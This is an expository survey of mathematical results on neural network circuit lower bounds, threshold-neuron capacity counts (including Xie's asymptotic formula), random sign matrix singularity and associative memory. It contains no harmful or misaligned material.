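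For t = 10 and q = 5, the error is at most one in a million and there are about 280 cut points. A step function of the same accuracy needs 500,000 steps. In the proof, t is a power of log n and q is about log n/log log n. These values make the error smaller than any chosen power of 1/n and add only logarithmic factors.

Although nearly every hidden neuron now contributes a polynomial, the count of functions does not become too large, because a neuron in the second layer only adds these polynomials, and a sum of polynomials of degree at most q also has degree at most q. One polynomial per second-layer neuron is therefore enough, and with so few free inputs its number of coefficients grows more slowly than any power of n. Ratios of polynomials approximate the sigmoid better for the same degree, but adding them raises the degree, so they would not work here.

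The rest of the proof follows Kane and Williams, but uses a slightly longer address and adapts the voting argument to a sigmoid output. A depth-three network that computes a particular explicit function needs at least order n^(3/2) neurons and n^(5/2) wires, each divided by a power of log n whose exponent depends on the size of the weights.

### Parity with 3n wires

The smoothness that complicates this proof also makes sigmoid networks more economical. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* constructs a depth-three network that computes parity, or any other function of the number of +1 inputs, with only about 3n wires:

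- One neuron reads all n inputs and outputs the sigmoid of N/n, where N is the number of +1 inputs. Neighbouring values of N give outputs at least 1/(6n) apart.
- Each of n neurons in the middle layer reads only that output. Neuron j subtracts the value halfway between N = j − 1 and N = j and multiplies the difference by about 12n·ln(10n). Its own output is then within 1/(10n) of 1 if N ≥ j, and within 1/(10n) of 0 otherwise.
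- The output neuron adds the middle outputs with alternating signs. The errors add up to at most 1/10, so the sum reveals the parity.

For n = 100, the network has 300 wires and its largest weight is about 8,300. A single threshold neuron cannot pass on the whole count because it outputs only one bit. Threshold networks of any fixed depth d need at least n^(1+α) wires for parity, where α > 0 depends on d. Sigmoid networks of this kind lose their advantage at depth two, where they need at least order n²/(log n)² wires for parity, and order n² is enough.

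### Total sensitivity of networks

The total sensitivity of a function, also called its average sensitivity, gives another limit on networks. If a function agrees with parity on a fraction q of all inputs, its total sensitivity is at least (2q − 1)n. If we flip a random coordinate of a random sign vector, the function agrees with parity both before and after the flip with probability at least 2q − 1. When it does, its output must change, because the parity changes.

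If the output neuron of a depth-two network receives input only from the s hidden neurons, flipping an input bit can change the output only if it changes at least one hidden neuron. Each threshold neuron has total sensitivity at most √n, so the network has total sensitivity at most s√n. To agree with parity on 99 per cent of inputs, the network therefore needs s ≥ 0.98√n, or 98 hidden neurons for n = 10,000. This bound has a better constant than the one from the restriction argument, but it does not apply if the output neuron also receives the inputs directly, and the method gives no comparable bound on the number of wires.

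For depth d, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* proves that a network of s sigmoid neurons, under the same conditions on weights and gap, has total sensitivity at most

s^(1−1/d) · n^(1−1/(2d)+o(1)).

A network therefore needs at least about n^(1/(2(d−1))) neurons to agree with parity on 99 per cent of inputs. Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan had proved a similar lower bound for threshold networks.

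The proof removes one layer at a time. A random restriction leaves the sensitivity per input unchanged on average, because a random sign vector together with a random free input is still a uniformly random pair. After the restriction, most neurons in the bottom layer are close to polynomials. The next layer can absorb these into its biases, which then become polynomials in the inputs instead of constants.

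The induction ends with a single neuron whose pre-activation is a polynomial, so it needs a sensitivity bound for thresholds of polynomials. For degree d, it uses the bound √n·(log n)^(O(d log d))·2^(O(d² log d)) from *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture* (Kane, 2012). *The estimates for Boolean surface area of polynomial threshold functions* (Chang, Slote and colleagues, 2026) also cites OpenAI's proof of the Gotsman-Linial conjecture, and that proof may slightly improve the result for networks.

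### Unbounded weights and greater depth

For depth-two threshold networks with arbitrary weights, Chen, Tal and Wang raised the lower bound on size to n^(5/2), up to logarithmic factors, in 2026, using a method of Williams that derives lower bounds from fast algorithms. At depth three, Kane and Williams's n^(3/2) is still the best known lower bound on the number of neurons, even if all weights are at most a power of n, so no explicit function is known to need more than polynomially many neurons at that depth.

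Kane and Williams cite a result of Allender and Koucký which implies that, for suitable functions, even a lower bound of n^1.1 neurons at every fixed depth would rule out fixed-depth networks of any polynomial size.

For sigmoid networks, the proof needs the limit on the weights above the bottom layer. The restriction lemma allows any weights, but larger weights in the upper layers could amplify the polynomial approximation errors arbitrarily, and the voting argument would also fail. Without limits on the weights or the final gap, the best bounds are of order n/log n neurons at depth two and n^(1/4) at greater depths, both for the function that selects one of n inputs by its address.

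Threshold networks never need weights above 2^(O(n log n)). For sigmoid networks, an analogous bound is known only at depth two. Sigmoid networks with unlimited weights can be much smaller than threshold networks. If the depth may grow with n, O(√(n log n)) sigmoid neurons can compute the parity of the number of positions in which two n-bit strings both have a 1, while threshold networks need order n neurons. No superlinear lower bound on wires is known for sigmoid networks of large fixed depth, even with weights at most a power of n. The 3n-wire construction shows that no function of the number of +1 inputs alone can give one.

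Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, prove a lower bound for ReLU networks of every depth with any weights, but it applies only to networks that compute the real-valued output exactly. Their function multiplies the square roots of the primes that the 0/1 inputs select. A network of depth n + 1 and constant width can compute it, and any network of depth d and width w that computes it must have w^d at least of order 2^n.

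The proof counts paths. On each input, the output is the sum of the weight products along the paths whose neurons are all on, so all 2^n outputs are sums of the same O(w^d) products. These outputs are linearly independent over the rational numbers, so there must be at least 2^n products.

This bound relies on infinite precision. Threshold networks of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute any polynomial number of the output's digits. Krishnan and Mossel also show why a version for yes-or-no outputs would be hard to prove. Suppose no ReLU network of polynomial width could compute some explicit function, even with polynomially many digits in its weights and a depth that grows with n, however slowly. Since two ReLU neurons can replace a threshold neuron, no threshold network of fixed depth and polynomial size could compute that function either, which would settle a long-standing open problem.

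## How many functions one threshold neuron can compute

A threshold neuron with n sign inputs has n weights and a bias, which determine the function it computes. Let T_n be the number of different functions on the 2^n sign inputs that it can compute. Baldi and Vershynin introduced the definition of the neuron's capacity as log₂ T_n. This is the number of bits needed to specify which function the neuron computes, so it limits how much information training can store in the weights.

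A neuron with one input can compute all four functions of that input, so T_1 = 4. With two inputs it can compute all 16 functions except parity and its negation, so T_2 = 14. The record-counting argument for shallow networks gives T_n ≤ (2^n + 1)^(n+1), so the capacity is at most about n² + n. A geometric count gives a smaller upper bound, and Erdős's theorem leads to a lower bound that nearly matches it.

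### Regions cut by hyperplanes

The bias and weights together are a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions. The pre-activation on an input x is the inner product of this point with (1, x), so the points with pre-activation zero form a hyperplane through the origin. The output on x changes only when the point crosses that hyperplane. The 2^n hyperplanes, one for each input, cut the space into regions, and two points in these regions give the same function exactly when they lie in the same region. A point on a hyperplane gives no new function, since raising the bias slightly moves it into a region without changing any output. So T_n is the number of regions.

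If we add a hyperplane H to others through the origin, it splits exactly those regions that it passes through. There are as many of these as there are regions that the earlier hyperplanes cut on H itself, which has one dimension fewer. With Pascal's rule, induction shows that h hyperplanes cut a space of d dimensions into at most

2 · [C(h − 1, 0) + C(h − 1, 1) + ... + C(h − 1, d − 1)]

regions, a bound due to Ludwig Schläfli. With h = 2^n and d = n + 1, the last term dominates, so T_n is at most about 2·C(2^n − 1, n).

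For n = 2 the bound is 14, the exact count. For n = 3 it is 128, but T_3 is 104. The bound is exact only if every n + 1 of the vectors (1, x) are linearly independent, and the corners of a cube do not satisfy this condition. On any square face, the two corners on one diagonal have the same sum as the two on the other, so the four vectors (1, x) for that face are linearly dependent.

### From regions to random sign vectors

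Yu. Zuev found that hyperplanes divide space into at least as many regions as they have different intersections, counting the whole space as one intersection. Anthony (2026) sketches the proof by induction in *Logarithmic asymptotics for polynomial threshold functions*. Adding a hyperplane H creates one new region for each region into which the existing hyperplanes divide H. Every new intersection lies inside H, and by induction H has at least as many regions as intersections. Each added hyperplane therefore adds at least as many regions as intersections.

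A set of n vectors of the form (1, x) is clean if the vectors are linearly independent and their span contains no other vector of this form. Different clean sets have different spans, so their hyperplanes have different intersections. The number of clean sets therefore gives a lower bound on T_n.

This count misses a factor of 2. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (Xie, 2026) recovers it by fixing one input vector and slicing through the regions on one side of its hyperplane. Each region has an opposite one on the other side, so the slice passes through half of all regions. The clean sets that avoid the fixed vector give different points in the slice, so T_n is at least twice their number. If almost all sets are clean, the lower bound is almost 2·C(2^n − 1, n), the same as the upper bound.

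Multiplying each of n random vectors (1, x) by an independent random sign doesn't change their span, but it turns them into random sign vectors of length N = n + 1. The count thus reduces to finding how likely the span of r = N − 1 random sign vectors of length N is to contain a sign vector other than the chosen ones and their negatives.

### Odlyzko's argument

In 1988 Odlyzko, in *On subspaces spanned by random selections of ±1 vectors*, answered the question for smaller r by applying Erdős's theorem to one coordinate at a time. Suppose m of the random vectors combine, with nonzero coefficients c_1, ..., c_m, to give a sign vector u. In coordinate j this means

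c_1 v_1j + c_2 v_2j + ... + c_m v_mj = u_j,

where v_ij is the j-th entry of the i-th vector. For fixed coefficients, the left-hand side is a Rademacher sum, and it must equal +1 or −1. By Erdős's theorem, it does so with probability at most 2·C(m, ⌊m/2⌋)/2^m.

The coefficients depend on the random vectors, but m coordinates are enough to determine them. If the m vectors are linearly independent on some m coordinates, each of the 2^m choices for the entries of u there gives exactly one set of coefficients. The other N − m coordinates are independent of these, and in every one of them the sum must hit ±1. There are C(N, m) ways to choose the m coordinates, so for linearly independent vectors the probability is at most

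C(N, m) · 2^m · (2·C(m, ⌊m/2⌋)/2^m)^(N−m).

This form is from *On linear-combinatorial problems associated with subspaces spanned by {±1}-vectors* (Irmatov, 2024). Odlyzko sets aside many more than m coordinates to determine the coefficients (about 0.65N extra when m is small), so that the vectors restricted to those coordinates are almost certainly linearly independent. We multiply by C(r, m) to cover every choice of m vectors.

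When m is small, almost all coordinates remain to be checked. For m = 5, each contributes a factor of 5/8, so the probability is exponentially small in N. When m is proportional to N, each remaining coordinate contributes a much smaller factor, about 1.6/√m, but fewer coordinates remain. There can also be up to 2^(3N) choices of vectors, coordinates and signs. Each remaining coordinate offsets a factor of only about √N in that count, so the argument works only if N − m exceeds roughly 6N/log₂ N, or 4.2N/ln N. Odlyzko's theorem allows r up to N − 10N/ln N, so N − m is at least 10N/ln N, more than twice the required amount.

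This range contains no positive r until N exceeds about 22,000, and for N = 100,000 it reaches only about 13,000 vectors.

Within the range, the most likely exception involves three vectors. Each entry of v_1 + v_2 + v_3 is ±3 where the three vectors agree and ±1 elsewhere. The sum is therefore a sign vector exactly when the three never all agree, which has probability (3/4)^N. The same holds for the three combinations in which one vector has a minus sign, so the expected number of exceptions of this kind is

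4 · C(r, 3) · (3/4)^N.

Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial had conjectured that these exceptions dominate, and Odlyzko proved that the total probability of an extra sign vector differs from this expression by at most order (7/10)^N. For N = 100 and r = 50, the expression equals 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The full Kalai-Linial-Odlyzko conjecture is that the estimate holds up to r = N − 1.

### Lower bounds on the capacity

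If a theorem covers only sets of r < n vectors, we can count clean sets of that size instead. There are about 2^(nr)/r! of them, so each missing vector costs roughly n bits of capacity. Zuev combined his inequality with Odlyzko's theorem in 1989 and obtained

log₂ T_n ≥ n² − 10n²/ln n, up to smaller terms.

This was the first proof that the capacity is asymptotically n². In 1965, Saburo Muroga had proved a lower bound of 0.33n², and Yajima and Ibaraki had proved one of about n²/2.

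Jeff Kahn, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi reduced the number of missing vectors to a constant in *On the probability that a random ±1-matrix is singular* (1995). The capacity, log₂ T_n, is therefore n² − n log₂ n with an error of order n, so T_n is still known only up to a factor exponential in n.

### Xie's theorem

Xie removed that uncertainty by proving that

T_n = 2 · C(2^n − 1, n) · (1 + O(n⁻⁹⁹)),

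or, in terms of capacity,

log₂ T_n = n² − log₂(n!) + 1 + O(n⁻⁹⁹).

Xie derives the formula from a theorem about the span of r random sign vectors, for r up to N − 1. With probability at least 1 − C·N⁻⁹⁹, the span contains no sign vectors except the chosen ones and their negatives. Any fixed exponent can replace the 99.

The proof considers what would follow if the span of N − 1 random sign vectors contained an extra sign vector v. There would then be a relation

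a_1v_1 + ... + a_(N−1)v_(N−1) + a_N v = 0

with whole-number coefficients that have no common factor and a_N ≠ 0.

The first step shows that more than half of these coefficients are almost certainly exponentially large. The relation requires a Rademacher sum with coefficients a_i to be zero in every coordinate. Erdős's theorem excludes relations with few nonzero coefficients, and a result from the 1995 paper excludes longer ones whose sum is zero with more than an exponentially small probability. In the remaining relations, each coordinate is exponentially unlikely to be zero. If half of their coefficients were small, those coefficients would have too few possible values to make up for that small probability in every coordinate.

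The vectors play symmetric roles, so Xie can then treat a_N as one of the large coefficients, which adds a factor of 2 to the probability. Cramer's rule shows that a_N divides a whole number Δ that depends only on v_1, ..., v_(N−1). Δ is the greatest common divisor of the determinants obtained by deleting one coordinate from these vectors, divided by 2^(N−2). An extra sign vector therefore requires Δ to be exponentially large.

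To show that Δ is rarely so large, Xie reduces the problem to a random matrix of zeros and ones with N − 2 rows and N − 1 columns. A prime p divides Δ exactly when this matrix loses rank modulo p, and the argument depends on the size of p:

- Primes up to a fixed power of N behave almost as they would for a matrix with uniformly random entries modulo p. Their combined contribution to log Δ is typically of order log N, far below the order N that an extra vector requires.
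- For larger primes up to e^(δN), where δ is a small constant, the probability of losing rank is about 1/p². These probabilities add up to less than any chosen power of 1/N.
- For primes above e^(δN), Xie uses inverse Littlewood-Offord theory. A loss of rank means that new columns fall into the span of earlier ones, so a random sum whose coefficients are the entries of a normal vector must be zero modulo p. If this is at all likely, nearly all the entries lie in a small GAP. There are so few such vectors that the earlier columns are almost certainly not all perpendicular to any of them.

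Xie's paper links to two ChatGPT conversations. In one, ChatGPT proves a weaker form of the theorem on T_n, showing that the error tends to zero but not how fast. In the other, it proves Xie's theorem on how often up to N − 1 random sign vectors are linearly dependent.

Irmatov (2020), in *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions*, had earlier claimed the formula T_n ~ 2·C(2^n − 1, n), using a topological count of subsets of the hyperplane arrangement. According to Xie, experts found unresolved issues in that argument. Irmatov's 2024 paper uses results from the 2020 paper to claim the full Kalai-Linial-Odlyzko conjecture, and Xie does not see how its proof gives the stated estimate either. The formula for T_n is correct, but Xie's span theorem is weaker than the full conjecture because it bounds the failure probability without identifying its leading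 term.

### Capacity with 10 and 100 inputs

The table gives bounds on the capacity in bits. Zuev's bound is negative at both sizes.

| Bound on log₂ T_n | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Muroga, lower | 33 | 3,305 |
| Yajima and Ibaraki, lower | 53 | 4,958 |
| Counting regions, upper | 79.1 | 9,476 |
| Counting records, upper | 110 | 10,100 |
| Xie's formula without its error term | 79.2 | 9,476 |

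The formula is clearly too high for n = 10. Exhaustive computer counts give T_9 ≈ 1.44 × 10^17, or 57.0 bits, whereas the formula gives 63.5 bits for n = 9. The gap grew from 4.7 bits at n = 7 to 5.7 at n = 8 and 6.5 at n = 9. If this trend continues, the capacity for n = 10 would be about 72 bits.

The three-vector exceptions explain the gap. Among 10 random sign vectors of length 11, the expected number of these exceptions is 20, so sets without exceptions are rare. The expected number falls to 0.03 for n = 50 and to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for n = 100. Xie does not compute the constant in the error term, so the theorem alone gives no guarantee at a particular n. But if three-vector exceptions dominate, as conjectured, the figure of 9,476 bits for n = 100 is accurate to a small fraction of a bit.

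A neuron with 100 inputs has 101 parameters, so it stores about 94 bits per parameter. Low precision therefore rules out almost all threshold functions. With eight-bit weights and bias, the neuron can compute at most 2^808 functions. With weights ±1 and no bias, a neuron with an odd number n of inputs can compute exactly 2^n functions, one for each weight vector, so its capacity is n bits.

The same counting shows how large whole-number weights must be. There are (2M + 1)^101 ways to choose 100 weights and a bias from the whole numbers between −M and M. With M = 2^92, these choices give at most about 2^9393 functions, so if the formula is accurate at n = 100, nearly all threshold functions need a weight or bias larger than 2^92 in absolute value. Baldi and Vershynin note that weights of size about n^(n/2) always suffice and are sometimes necessary, and they ask what size suffices for most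 functions.

Although the capacity is of order n², far fewer labelled examples, if well chosen, can distinguish one threshold function from all the others. Xie proves that the average size of the smallest such set approaches 2n, or about 200 examples for 100 inputs, which answers a question of Martin Anthony. These examples correspond to the walls of the function's region, so they differ from one function to another.

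### Neurons with polynomial pre-activations

Zuev's approach also works for neurons that apply a threshold to a polynomial of the inputs. Baldi and Vershynin replace each input x by the list of all products of at most d of its coordinates, which has

m = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

entries. A polynomial of degree d in x is a linear function of this longer list, so the number of functions is again a number of regions, now cut by 2^n hyperplanes in m dimensions.

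They proved that for fixed d the capacity is asymptotically n·m, or about n^(d+1)/d!. The neuron thus stores about n bits per coefficient, as it does when d = 1. Michael Saks's earlier lower bound, C(n, d + 1) bits, was smaller by a factor of about d + 1. For n = 100 and d = 2, there are 5,051 coefficients, and counting regions gives an upper bound of about 450,000 bits.

The lower bound is harder to prove than in the linear case because the m products are not independent. Baldi and Vershynin divide the n coordinates into two groups. Products of coordinates in the larger group determine the coefficients of any linear relation, by a coding theory theorem of Abbe, Shpilka and Wigderson. From the smaller group, Baldi and Vershynin use only the individual coordinates. These give independent Rademacher sums, so Erdős's bound applies as in Odlyzko's proof.

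Anthony extended the result to every degree from 1 to n. The logarithm of the number of functions matches the logarithm of the region bound up to a relative error of order (log n)²/n. Low-degree neurons still compute only a tiny share of all functions. *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (Anthony, 2026) proves that the lowest degree that suffices for a random function is almost always n/2, or one of the two nearest whole numbers if n is odd.

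### Singular sign matrices

If we choose n random sign vectors of length n instead of n − 1, they are linearly dependent exactly when the n × n matrix with these rows is singular. Suppose the first n − 1 rows are independent, and let a be a nonzero vector perpendicular to all of them. The matrix is singular exactly when the last row is also perpendicular to a, that is, when a Rademacher sum with coefficients a_1, ..., a_n equals zero.

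If a has k nonzero entries, Erdős's theorem bounds this probability by 0.80/√k. Komlós used this bound to show that a random n × n sign matrix is singular with probability at most of order 1/√n. But most vectors a have little arithmetic structure, so the true probability is usually far smaller. Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi proved the first exponential bound on the singularity probability, 0.999^n. Tao and Vu lowered the base to 0.939 and then to 3/4, Bourgain, Vu and Wood to 0.707, and Tikhomirov to 1/2 + o(1).

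The base cannot be less than 1/2, because two rows are equal or opposite with probability 2/2^n. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rows and as many pairs of columns, so these coincidences have total probability about 2n²/2^n. The long-standing conjecture was that all other causes of singularity are negligible in comparison. Hu, Song and Wu (2026), in *Sharp singularity asymptotics for discrete random matrices*, proved it:

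P(singular) = (2 + o(1)) · n²/2^n.

For n = 100 the main term is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁶.

Tikhomirov chose the coefficient vector a at random from a fine grid and bounded the probability that its sum has a large atom, whereas the usual approach is to describe the vectors with this property. Multiplying this probability bound by the number of grid points gives a bound on the number of such vectors in the grid. The estimate loses a factor of (1 + η)^n for an arbitrarily small fixed η, which is too much to separate 2n²/2^n from other terms. Hu and colleagues reduced the loss to a power of n by averaging high moments of the characteristic function over the random coefficients.

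Xie proved that r ≤ n − 1 random sign vectors are linearly dependent with probability r(r − 1)/2^n, up to an exponentially smaller error. The dependence almost always arises because two of the vectors are equal or opposite. With n vectors, the matrix whose rows are the vectors is square, so two equal or opposite columns also make it singular, and the probability roughly doubles.

A matrix can also be nearly singular without being singular. Its smallest singular value, the least factor by which it stretches any vector, measures how close it is. *The smallest singular value of a random sign matrix* (2026) proves a conjecture of Spielman and Teng that, for an n × n random sign matrix, the probability that this value is at most t/√n is at most t plus an exponentially small term. For Gaussian entries, the same bound holds without the extra term.

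### Memories without false ones

Odlyzko's question came from a model of associative memory, in which a network of n threshold neurons should recover a stored sign vector from a damaged copy. Personnaz, Guyon and Dreyfus proposed the projection rule, which stores r linearly independent memories by computing the matrix P that projects any vector onto their span. The network replaces an input x with the signs of the entries of Px, and repeats. A stored memory lies in the span, so P leaves it unchanged.

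Kanter and Sompolinsky analysed the rule using an energy equal to half the squared distance from x to the span, minus n/2. The lowest-energy states are therefore exactly the sign vectors in the span. Any extra sign vector in the span is a false memory with the same energy as the true ones.

By Xie's theorem, with n − 1 random memories, the only lowest-energy states are almost certainly the memories and their negatives. With n random memories, the span is almost certainly the whole space, so every sign vector has the lowest energy. The largest number of random memories that almost certainly creates no other lowest-energy states is therefore n − 1.

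This does not mean that a network can usefully store n − 1 memories. If the input is a stored memory with the sign of entry i flipped, the network corrects that entry in the next state only if the i-th diagonal entry of P is below 1/2. The diagonal entries of P average r/n, so beyond n/2 memories the network typically fails to correct even one wrong sign. With n − 1 memories, P removes only the component of the input x along a single direction. This typically changes each entry by order 1/√n, so the network leaves almost every input unchanged.

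A weaker kind of false memory is a sign vector that lies outside the span but is closer to it than any vector obtained by flipping one of its signs. Odlyzko reported a conjecture that these appear once r/n exceeds 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, and wrote that the coordinate-by-coordinate method gives no information about the conjecture.
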